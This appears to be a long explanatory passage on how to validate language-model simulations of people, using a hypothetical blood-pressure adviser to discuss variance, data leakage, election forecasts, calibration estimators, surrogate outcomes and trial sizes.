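
Simulated survey respondents are usually too alike, and in a simulated society this can distort how many people follow advice as well as how much their responses vary. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied groups in which each person acts once enough others have done so. Suppose 100 neighbours hear advice to join an exercise class. One will join alone, another will join once one person has, another once two have, and so on up to 99. The first person joins, which leads the second to join, and eventually all 100 do.

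A simulator could get the average of these thresholds right but halve their spread, so that they run from about 25 to 74. Nobody in the simulation would then be willing to go first, so nobody would join, and the forecast would be wrong about all 100 people. Yet this simulator's standard-deviation ratio, about 0.5, would be higher than Llama 4's in three of the four cooperation experiments.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that language models tend to act as an "average persona", which limits what researchers can claim because the rare people who start or stop a cascade are missing. They reviewed 21 prominent studies, of which 14 compared their results with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variance, and most of those found less variance in the simulations than among people. Nine of the 21 studies asked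 questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinion polarises, and only four of these checked both the average and the variance.

Some questions need less variety. In the driving example, travel times depend only on how many cars use each road, so a simulator could predict them with identical drivers if it put the right number on each road. Wu and colleagues cite a simulation in which language models reproduced Schelling's segregated neighbourhoods even though the agents were fairly similar. But they also point out that when everyone behaves alike, researchers can often calculate the result without a simulation. A lack of variety therefore tends to distort results most on the questions where an agent society would be most useful.

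Wu and colleagues therefore argue that when simulated agents vary too little, researchers should claim only broad patterns, such as a shortcut becoming congested, and not a precise share of drivers or the story of one driver. Even broad patterns can depend on the model. Their paper describes one study in which older models kept forgiving opponents who defected, and another in which models never cooperated again after a betrayal.

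The published version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), covers 35 studies. In 15 of them, the only evidence of realism was the judgement of a person or, sometimes, another language model. About half made some objective comparison with outside data, an improvement on older agent-based models. But researchers often compared the wrong thing, such as the style of simulated posts when the question was how an algorithm affects what people share.

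Most of the 35 studies also relied on a single run, partly because of cost, so their results could have been flukes. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a small society of 100 agents would cost about $100 per run with GPT-4.1 at mid-2025 prices. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs of every combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $100,000. Cheaper models make repeated runs more affordable. Wu and colleagues found that 20 of their 21 studies had varied at least one thing, such as the prompt or the model. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026) still described the methods for validating these simulations as "nascent".

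Larooij and Törnberg doubt that language models will solve this problem, because the models make it harder to tell why an agent did something. Anyone can read and change the rule in Schelling's model, whereas a language model's behavior depends on billions of parameters. A language model may also reproduce a well-known social pattern because descriptions of it were in the training data.

Defenders of agent societies reply that an unvalidated model can be useful if researchers treat its results as hypotheses. Wu and colleagues think social simulation should be used primarily to suggest explanations, rather than to copy or predict a real society. Larooij and Törnberg also see a place for it early in theorising, as a quick way to try out ideas.

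This defence works well for a developer looking for ways advice could go wrong. An agent society might show drivers crowding onto the back road, or patients sharing tablets after one of them runs out, which a simulation of one person at a time would miss. The developer could then release the adviser in one district first and count the cars on the back road to check whether the crowding occurs.

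## How such a simulator could be validated

A developer who wants to use a simulator to replace a trial or make it smaller has to know how far the simulator's forecasts tend to be from what happens to real people. Measuring this requires a test on real people, and a good score means little unless the developer designs the test before seeing the results.

### What to fix in advance

Suppose a company says that its simulator predicts with 90% accuracy how patients respond to advice. To check this, an outsider needs to know which patients and advice the claim covers, what counts as a response and how the company calculated the 90%. If the company can decide these things after seeing the results, it can usually find a combination that makes the simulator look accurate. With 20 independent combinations that each have a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

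For the blood-pressure adviser, the developer might write down the following:

| | Example | What can happen if the developer leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in England with a prescription for blood-pressure tablets | The test includes only keen volunteers |
| Kind of advice | Reminders, and answers about side effects | Success with reminders becomes a claim about changing doses |
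| Outcome | Prescriptions collected and measured blood pressure | Stated intentions replace tablets taken |
| Horizon | Six months | The developer reports whichever month fitted best |
| Score | Error in the forecast effect, compared with the best baseline's error | A high correlation hides effects twice the real size |

The list should also include four baselines. The first runs the same model without personas, to test whether the personas add anything. The second gives the model only demographic facts, to test whether the long interviews add anything. The third predicts the average effect from earlier trials for every patient, and the fourth uses predictions from a panel of experts.

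Leaving out personas can reverse a simulation's result. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked simulated clients to read revised versions of a business contract. With personas, the acceptance rate was 17.25 percentage points higher for a version with new payment and liability terms than for one with only new liability terms. Without personas, it was 15.5 points lower. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the missing personas may not explain the whole reversal. No real clients read the contracts, so nobody knows which ranking was right, and Zhu and colleagues present their results as ideas to test on people.

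Experts can be a weak baseline. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The panel included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Their median forecast was that 12% of the novices without a language model would succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did. The models also helped less than most of the panel expected. A simulator could beat such a panel and still be too inaccurate to rely on, so its developer should report the size of its errors as well as whether it beat the panel.

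### Why forecasts must predate the results

Results that have leaked into the training data make a simulator look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model predicts 95% of leaked results correctly and 60% of new ones. If half the results in a test have leaked, it scores 77.5%, and nobody can tell from that score alone how well it would predict the results of new advice.

Leakage is hard to rule out after the fact because most companies don't publish their training data, and a result may have appeared in a conference talk or a draft long before the paper came out. Luke Hewitt, whose team tested GPT-4 on the 70 survey experiments, told Miller that newer models are harder to vet because they were trained on more recent studies and can search the web. He suggests that researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online. Such care is rare, and *This human study did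 not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human subjects, in which only Hewitt's team had compared the model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions.

The safest approach is to record the forecasts before the results exist. The next best is to use results that became public only after the model's training data ended, as Vivalt (2026) did in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Vivalt gave six models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no web access. Vivalt also searched for earlier disclosures of the results and excluded any study that had one. The models recalled some results from the excluded studies but none from the rest, which suggests the search was worthwhile.

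The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a mean squared error of 0.021 squared standard deviations. Always predicting no effect would have given an error of 0.040, and predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given 0.035. The models also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of the results. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of them.

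This is the best evidence so far that language models can forecast the size of effects they haven't read about, though the sample has only 21 papers and favours studies with detailed plans, which may be easier to forecast. The models read a plan and gave a number without playing any people, which takes far less computation than simulating ten thousand patients. A direct forecast of this kind should therefore be another baseline. If the simulated patients can't beat it, they add nothing to the forecast of the average effect.

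### Fourteen Senate races

Elections are a convenient test because the outcome is a count of real actions on a known date. For the 2026 US Senate elections, Verasight created 1,000 personas in each of 14 states and had a version of GPT-6 estimate how each persona would vote. It froze the forecasts five weeks before election day, so the results couldn't have influenced them. Verasight sells surveys of real people and would benefit if simulated surveys failed.

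| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the error in both columns came from the shared lean. Without it, the typical errors would have been about 6.0 points for the simulation (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls. Because the errors tended to go in the same direction across races, the 14 races provide much less evidence than 14 independent tests would. The result doesn't support replacing polls with simulated voters, though it doesn't prove that polls will always do better.

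The simulated voters mostly got the direction of differences between groups right but made the differences too small. Pew found the opposite error, so developers can't correct this by always shrinking or always stretching the gaps. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Party loyalty is a weak predictor of how these people will vote. Patients who have never used an AI adviser may be similarly hard to predict, because there is no record of how they react to one.

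### Consistent answers can be wrong

Developers sometimes check a simulator by running it again. This tests its *reliability*, which is whether it gives the same result each time, but not its *validity*, which is whether the result is correct for what it is meant to describe. A bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms is reliable but not valid.

Steffen Jahn and colleagues measured both how consistent simulated survey answers were and how closely they matched human ones (*Consistently Wrong*, on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three successive weeks, using three samples of real people and 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. When a model generated the respondents in a single batch, its data passed 59% of the consistency checks on average. A two-stage method, which first created a varied set of personas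 and then expanded it, raised this to 86%, almost the same as the 87% for real people. But nearly every method scored below 0.50 for matching the human answers, and the more elaborate methods improved this score much less than they improved consistency.

A developer who gets the same forecast three weeks running has learned very little about whether patients will take their tablets. Repeating the forecast is still worth doing because it can reveal a bad simulator. If the forecast changes every week, most of those forecasts must be wrong.

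### Checking for resemblance and correcting the error

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of justifying the use of simulated people. In *heuristic* validation, researchers show that simulated people resemble real people in one setting, then rely on the simulation alone in a related setting. Most of the studies described so far could support only this kind of argument. In *statistical calibration*, researchers collect some human responses to the question of interest and use them to correct the simulated responses.

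Heuristic validation can fail even when the simulator is very accurate. Suppose 50% of patients take their tablets without some advice and 55% with it. A simulator predicts everyone in the first group correctly, but wrongly predicts that another 5% of the second group take their tablets. It is right about 97.5% of people, but it estimates the effect as 10 points instead of 5. Errors distort the estimated effect most when they are more common in one group than in the other. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy. When the researchers used those labels in a regression, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

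#### The combined estimator

Calibration starts with the simulated average and adds the average error, measured on a small sample of real people:

> combined estimate = (average simulated outcome for many people) + (average of real outcome − simulated outcome for a few real people)

Suppose 72% of 50,000 simulated patients take their tablets. The developer also follows 200 real patients, of whom 55% take theirs, and simulates the same 200, of whom 70% do. The simulator overestimates by 70 − 55 = 15 points, so the combined estimate is 72 − 15 = 57%. This is slightly higher than the 55% among the real patients because the simulator predicts that those 200 are a little less likely to take their tablets than the population as a whole. To estimate the effect of advice, the developer calculates a combined estimate for people with the advice and another for people without it, then subtracts the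 second from the first.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) explains why a biased simulator doesn't bias the result. If *y* is the real outcome and *f* the simulated one, the expected value of the estimate is E(f) + E(y − f), which equals E(y) whatever the simulator predicts. This works only if the real people are a random sample of the population that the simulated people represent. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) adds that the developer mustn't train the model on the people whose outcomes are later used to correct it, because its errors on them would look too small.

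Removing the bias doesn't make the estimate precise. With a very large number of simulated people, its variance is about Var(y − f) / n, where *y* is a real person's outcome, *f* is the simulated outcome for that person, and *n* is the number of real people. Suppose the simulated outcomes vary as much as the real ones but correlate with them at only 0.20. The variance of the difference is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 1.6 times that of the real outcomes, so 200 real patients with the simulator give an estimate only as precise as 125 would give without it.

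Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the simulated outcomes a weight, λ:

> estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average for many people − simulated average for the *n* real people)
>
> variance ≈ [ Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f) ] / n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f) / Var(f). Substituting that value gives:

> smallest variance ≈ Var(y) × (1 − r²) / n

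If *r* is the correlation between the real and simulated outcomes, the simulator reduces the variance by a fraction r². With the simulator, *n* real people therefore give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − r²) people would without it.

| Correlation | 200 real people count as |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 208 |
| 0.50 | 267 |
| 0.70 | 392 |
| 0.90 | 1,053 |

At a correlation of 0.20, roughly the average for the Columbia twins, thousands of simulated patients are worth about eight real ones. With very few real people, even the weighted version can do harm, because the developer must estimate the weight from the same small sample. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for data that follow a bell curve, the weighted version helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of real people. At 0.20, that requires more than 27 real people.

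The gains in practice have been modest too. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, and another study in which the gain was at most 14%. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys. Statistical models trained on survey data raised the effective sample size by about 7–12%, and language models helped less.

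Better methods may add a little. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proposes filtering out poor predictions, since mixing them with good ones can make the estimate worse. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) deals with how to divide a limited number of human answers between questions. But no such method can extract information that the simulator doesn't have. Calibration makes a poor simulator safe to use, but not necessarily useful. It also corrects an average, so the developer can't use it to identify which patients the advice will harm.

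### Correcting a forecast before anyone has heard the advice

The combined estimator needs real responses to the new advice. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a correction for cases without them, based on people's responses to earlier questions.

Suppose a developer knows how 500 patients responded to ten earlier pieces of advice and has a digital twin of each patient. The twins respond to the same ten pieces and to a new, eleventh one. The developer fits a statistical rule that predicts a twin's eleventh response from its first ten, then applies it to each patient's ten real responses to predict how that patient would respond to the new advice. This can work even if the twins are quite inaccurate, as long as their responses to different pieces of advice are related to one another as people's are.

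Fan and colleagues tested this on film ratings by 500 people, hiding all the human ratings of one film at a time. The twins' ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.35. Adding each person's other ratings to the prompt raised this to 0.41, and the best version of the correction raised it to 0.52. Across their tests, the best correction improved the correlation by 11% to 417%, though a very large percentage can mean the original correlation was close to zero.

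The method's central assumption may well fail for advice. For example, simulated patients who follow advice about vitamins might also tend to follow advice about tablets, while many real vitamin enthusiasts distrust tablets. The correction would then move the forecast in the wrong direction for those patients. There are already signs of this problem in survey research, where simulated people often combine opinions in ways that real people don't. The developer can withhold the real responses to an old piece of advice and check whether the method recovers them, but only real responses to the new advice can show whether the method worked for that advice.

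### When the outcome is ten years away

Blood-pressure advice is meant to prevent strokes, many of which would happen a decade later. A trial that started today and counted strokes for ten years would finish after people had stopped using the simulator it tested. Even short trials have this problem. Wani (2026) argues in *AI RCTs Are Booming* that randomised trials are difficult to run on a technology that changes quickly while its adoption grows.

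Medical researchers often use a *surrogate outcome* instead, something they can measure early that predicts the outcome they care about. Blood pressure after six months can be a surrogate for strokes over ten years. This requires a strong assumption:

> P(stroke, given blood pressure and advice) = P(stroke, given blood pressure)

Once researchers know a patient's blood pressure, also knowing whether the patient received the advice doesn't help them predict the risk of a stroke. This holds only if the advice affects strokes solely through blood pressure, and a given blood pressure carries the same stroke risk with or without the advice.

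Advice can break this assumption more easily than a tablet can, because it can change anything a person does. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 patients would have a stroke within ten years without the adviser, and that the adviser lowers their blood pressure enough that this would normally fall to 30. But some patients, reassured by their new readings, start smoking again, which causes 12 more strokes. The total is then 42, two more than without the adviser, although the surrogate predicted ten fewer. An adviser trained to lower the six-month reading could also make that reading misleading by teaching patients to take their tablets carefully in the week before a check-up.

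A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still harm patients. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. A developer who uses a surrogate should therefore also measure other things the advice might change, such as smoking, and keep following some of the patients after releasing the adviser.

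Existing records can sometimes supply long-term outcomes. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used American tax records to estimate how job training affects earnings. Their "digital twins" are statistical predictions of what each trainee would have earned without the training, and involve no language model. They compared the resulting estimates with 37 randomised trials and found that the typical error was about as large as that of the trials themselves. (Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.)

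Chetty and colleagues used the 37 trials to estimate how their method's bias varies, rather than to test whether the method was unbiased. This let them put a realistic margin of error on estimates for programmes without a trial. Developers of simulators could do the same. Suppose a simulator has forecast the effects of 20 kinds of advice on adherence. Its forecasts were 3 points too high on average, and their errors had a standard deviation of 4 points. If it forecasts an 8-point gain from a new kind of advice, the developer should expect a gain of about 5 points, with a plausible range from roughly −3 to 13. That is a useful guess, but adherence could also fall, so it isn't enough evidence to release the adviser.

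### New kinds of advice

That margin of error is valid only if the next kind of advice resembles the previous 20. In a 2025 post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman argued that language models may be good at filling in missing answers within a familiar study, but there is less reason to expect them to do well in new scenarios. Most successful replications have been of average effects in broad American samples, and Hullman expects more distortion when researchers look at particular groups or at differences between people.

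A simulator tested on reminders has mostly had to predict forgetfulness. If the adviser starts telling patients to question their doctor's prescription, the simulator has to predict trust, embarrassment and the doctor's reaction. Its results on reminders provide hardly any information about how well it can predict those.

Hullman and colleagues describe a partial solution, the random sampling that Manning and Horton used for their economic games. A developer might list 400 pieces of advice that the adviser could give and run trials of 40 chosen at random. If the simulator correctly predicts the direction of the effect for 36 of them, its accuracy over the whole list is probably between 77% and 96%. This estimate holds even if the model has memorised some of the cases, but it doesn't cover advice outside the list, which an adviser that writes its own replies could soon give.

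### A trial with sealed forecasts

In a full test of the blood-pressure adviser, the developer would recruit patients, interview them about their health, work and habits, and build a twin of each one. A negative control question would be used to confirm that the simulated people were the same with and without the adviser. The simulator would then forecast what happens to each patient in both conditions. An independent organisation would store these forecasts, along with those from the baselines and the experts, before the researchers randomly assigned each patient to the adviser or to an ordinary leaflet.

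Nobody would change the adviser or the simulator until the trial ended. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, treat transparency, repeatability and verification as a principle alongside the four kinds of validity that experimenters traditionally check. Here that would mean keeping the exact model versions and prompts so that someone else could rerun the forecasts. After six months, the researchers would open the forecasts and compare them with the results:

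| Sealed forecast | What the trial measures |
|---|---|
| Adherence with and without the adviser | Prescriptions collected in each group |
| Average effect | Difference in average blood pressure between the groups |
| Spread of effects | Whether the patients with the largest forecast benefits gain the most |
| Share harmed | Difference in serious problems, such as fainting or emergency visits |

The spread of effects is difficult to check because no patient is in both groups. Suppose blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points in the leaflet group and 17 in the adviser group. The standard deviation of the individual effects could then be anything from 2 points to 32. The researchers can learn more by using the sealed forecasts to sort patients into five equal groups, from the largest predicted benefit to the smallest. Each contains some patients with the adviser and some without,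 so the researchers can estimate the effect in each. If the simulator predicted large benefits in one group and harm in another, but the adviser helped all five equally, its forecasts were no use for identifying who would benefit.

The trial similarly cannot show what share of patients the adviser harmed. If 6% of patients given the leaflet and 7% of those given the adviser have a serious problem, the adviser may have harmed 1 in 100, or it may have harmed 3 in 100 and protected 2 in 100 others. The sealed forecast should therefore state the net increase in serious problems, which the trial can measure.

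#### How many people it takes

Suppose the adviser harms 1 patient in 100. If the harm never happened otherwise, 300 patients would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But most harms also happen to people who receive no advice. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs approximately:

> people per group = 7.85 × [ p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

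Here p₀ is the rate of the problem without the advice and p₁ the rate with it.

| Rate without the advice | Rate with the advice | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 800 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 6% | 7% | 9,500 |

The last row starts from about the rate at which people got markedly worse in the UK trial of personal advice. If a fifth of the patients dropped out, the developer would need to recruit nearly 24,000 people, about ten times as many as that trial had.

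Using the simulator in a combined estimator would hardly reduce the number of participants needed. Even if its forecasts of harm correlated with real harm at 0.20, which is optimistic for something so rare, each group would need only about 380 fewer people than the 9,500 otherwise required.

A simulator that could identify which patients were at risk would reduce the number of participants needed far more. Suppose it correctly identified a fifth of the patients that included everyone the adviser would harm. In that fifth, the rate of serious problems would rise from 6% to 11%, compared with 6% to 7% across all patients, and about 480 patients with the adviser and 480 without would be enough to detect the rise. The whole trial would then need about 2,400 people per group instead of 9,500. The researchers would still have to follow the other four-fifths, in case the simulator had put some of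 the vulnerable patients there.

### The optimists and the sceptics

In July 2025, Jacy Anthis told Miller that simulations of people face five challenges. The models' answers vary too little, rely on stereotypes and are skewed toward pleasing the user. Models can also reach human-sounding answers in unhuman ways, and they generalise poorly beyond the data they have. Anthis considered these challenges tractable and thought another year of work could bring substantial improvements.

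That year has passed, and the forecast was partly right. Interviews and further training have made twins more varied and less stereotyped, at least on familiar survey questions. Anthis expected the last two challenges to be harder and said that solving them may require a general theory of how language models work, which nobody has. Poor generalisation matters most for new advice. Hewitt's case for simulation depends less on solving that problem, because Hewitt would use simulations to help choose messages and then test those messages on people. A wrong forecast would waste part of an experiment but wouldn't put a harmful adviser into use.

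Recht sees no reason to think that digital twins are more than the illusion Joseph Weizenbaum described half a century ago, when people attributed understanding to a simple chatbot. But Recht also calls language models excellent at prediction and cites Vivalt's results. Recht argues that a forecast doesn't require talking to people or simulating conversations with them. Political scientists can often predict elections from economic growth and the president's approval rating. On this view, a model may forecast the average effect of advice well because it draws on a lot of information about similar trials, and simulating the ten thousand patients adds nothing to the forecast.

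A sealed trial could settle much of this disagreement. The developer would ask the same model for two sets of forecasts, one made by simulating each patient and one made directly from the trial's plan and the patients' records. If both sets identified the patients whom the adviser harmed equally well, Recht would be right that the simulations add nothing, and the developer could stop paying for them.
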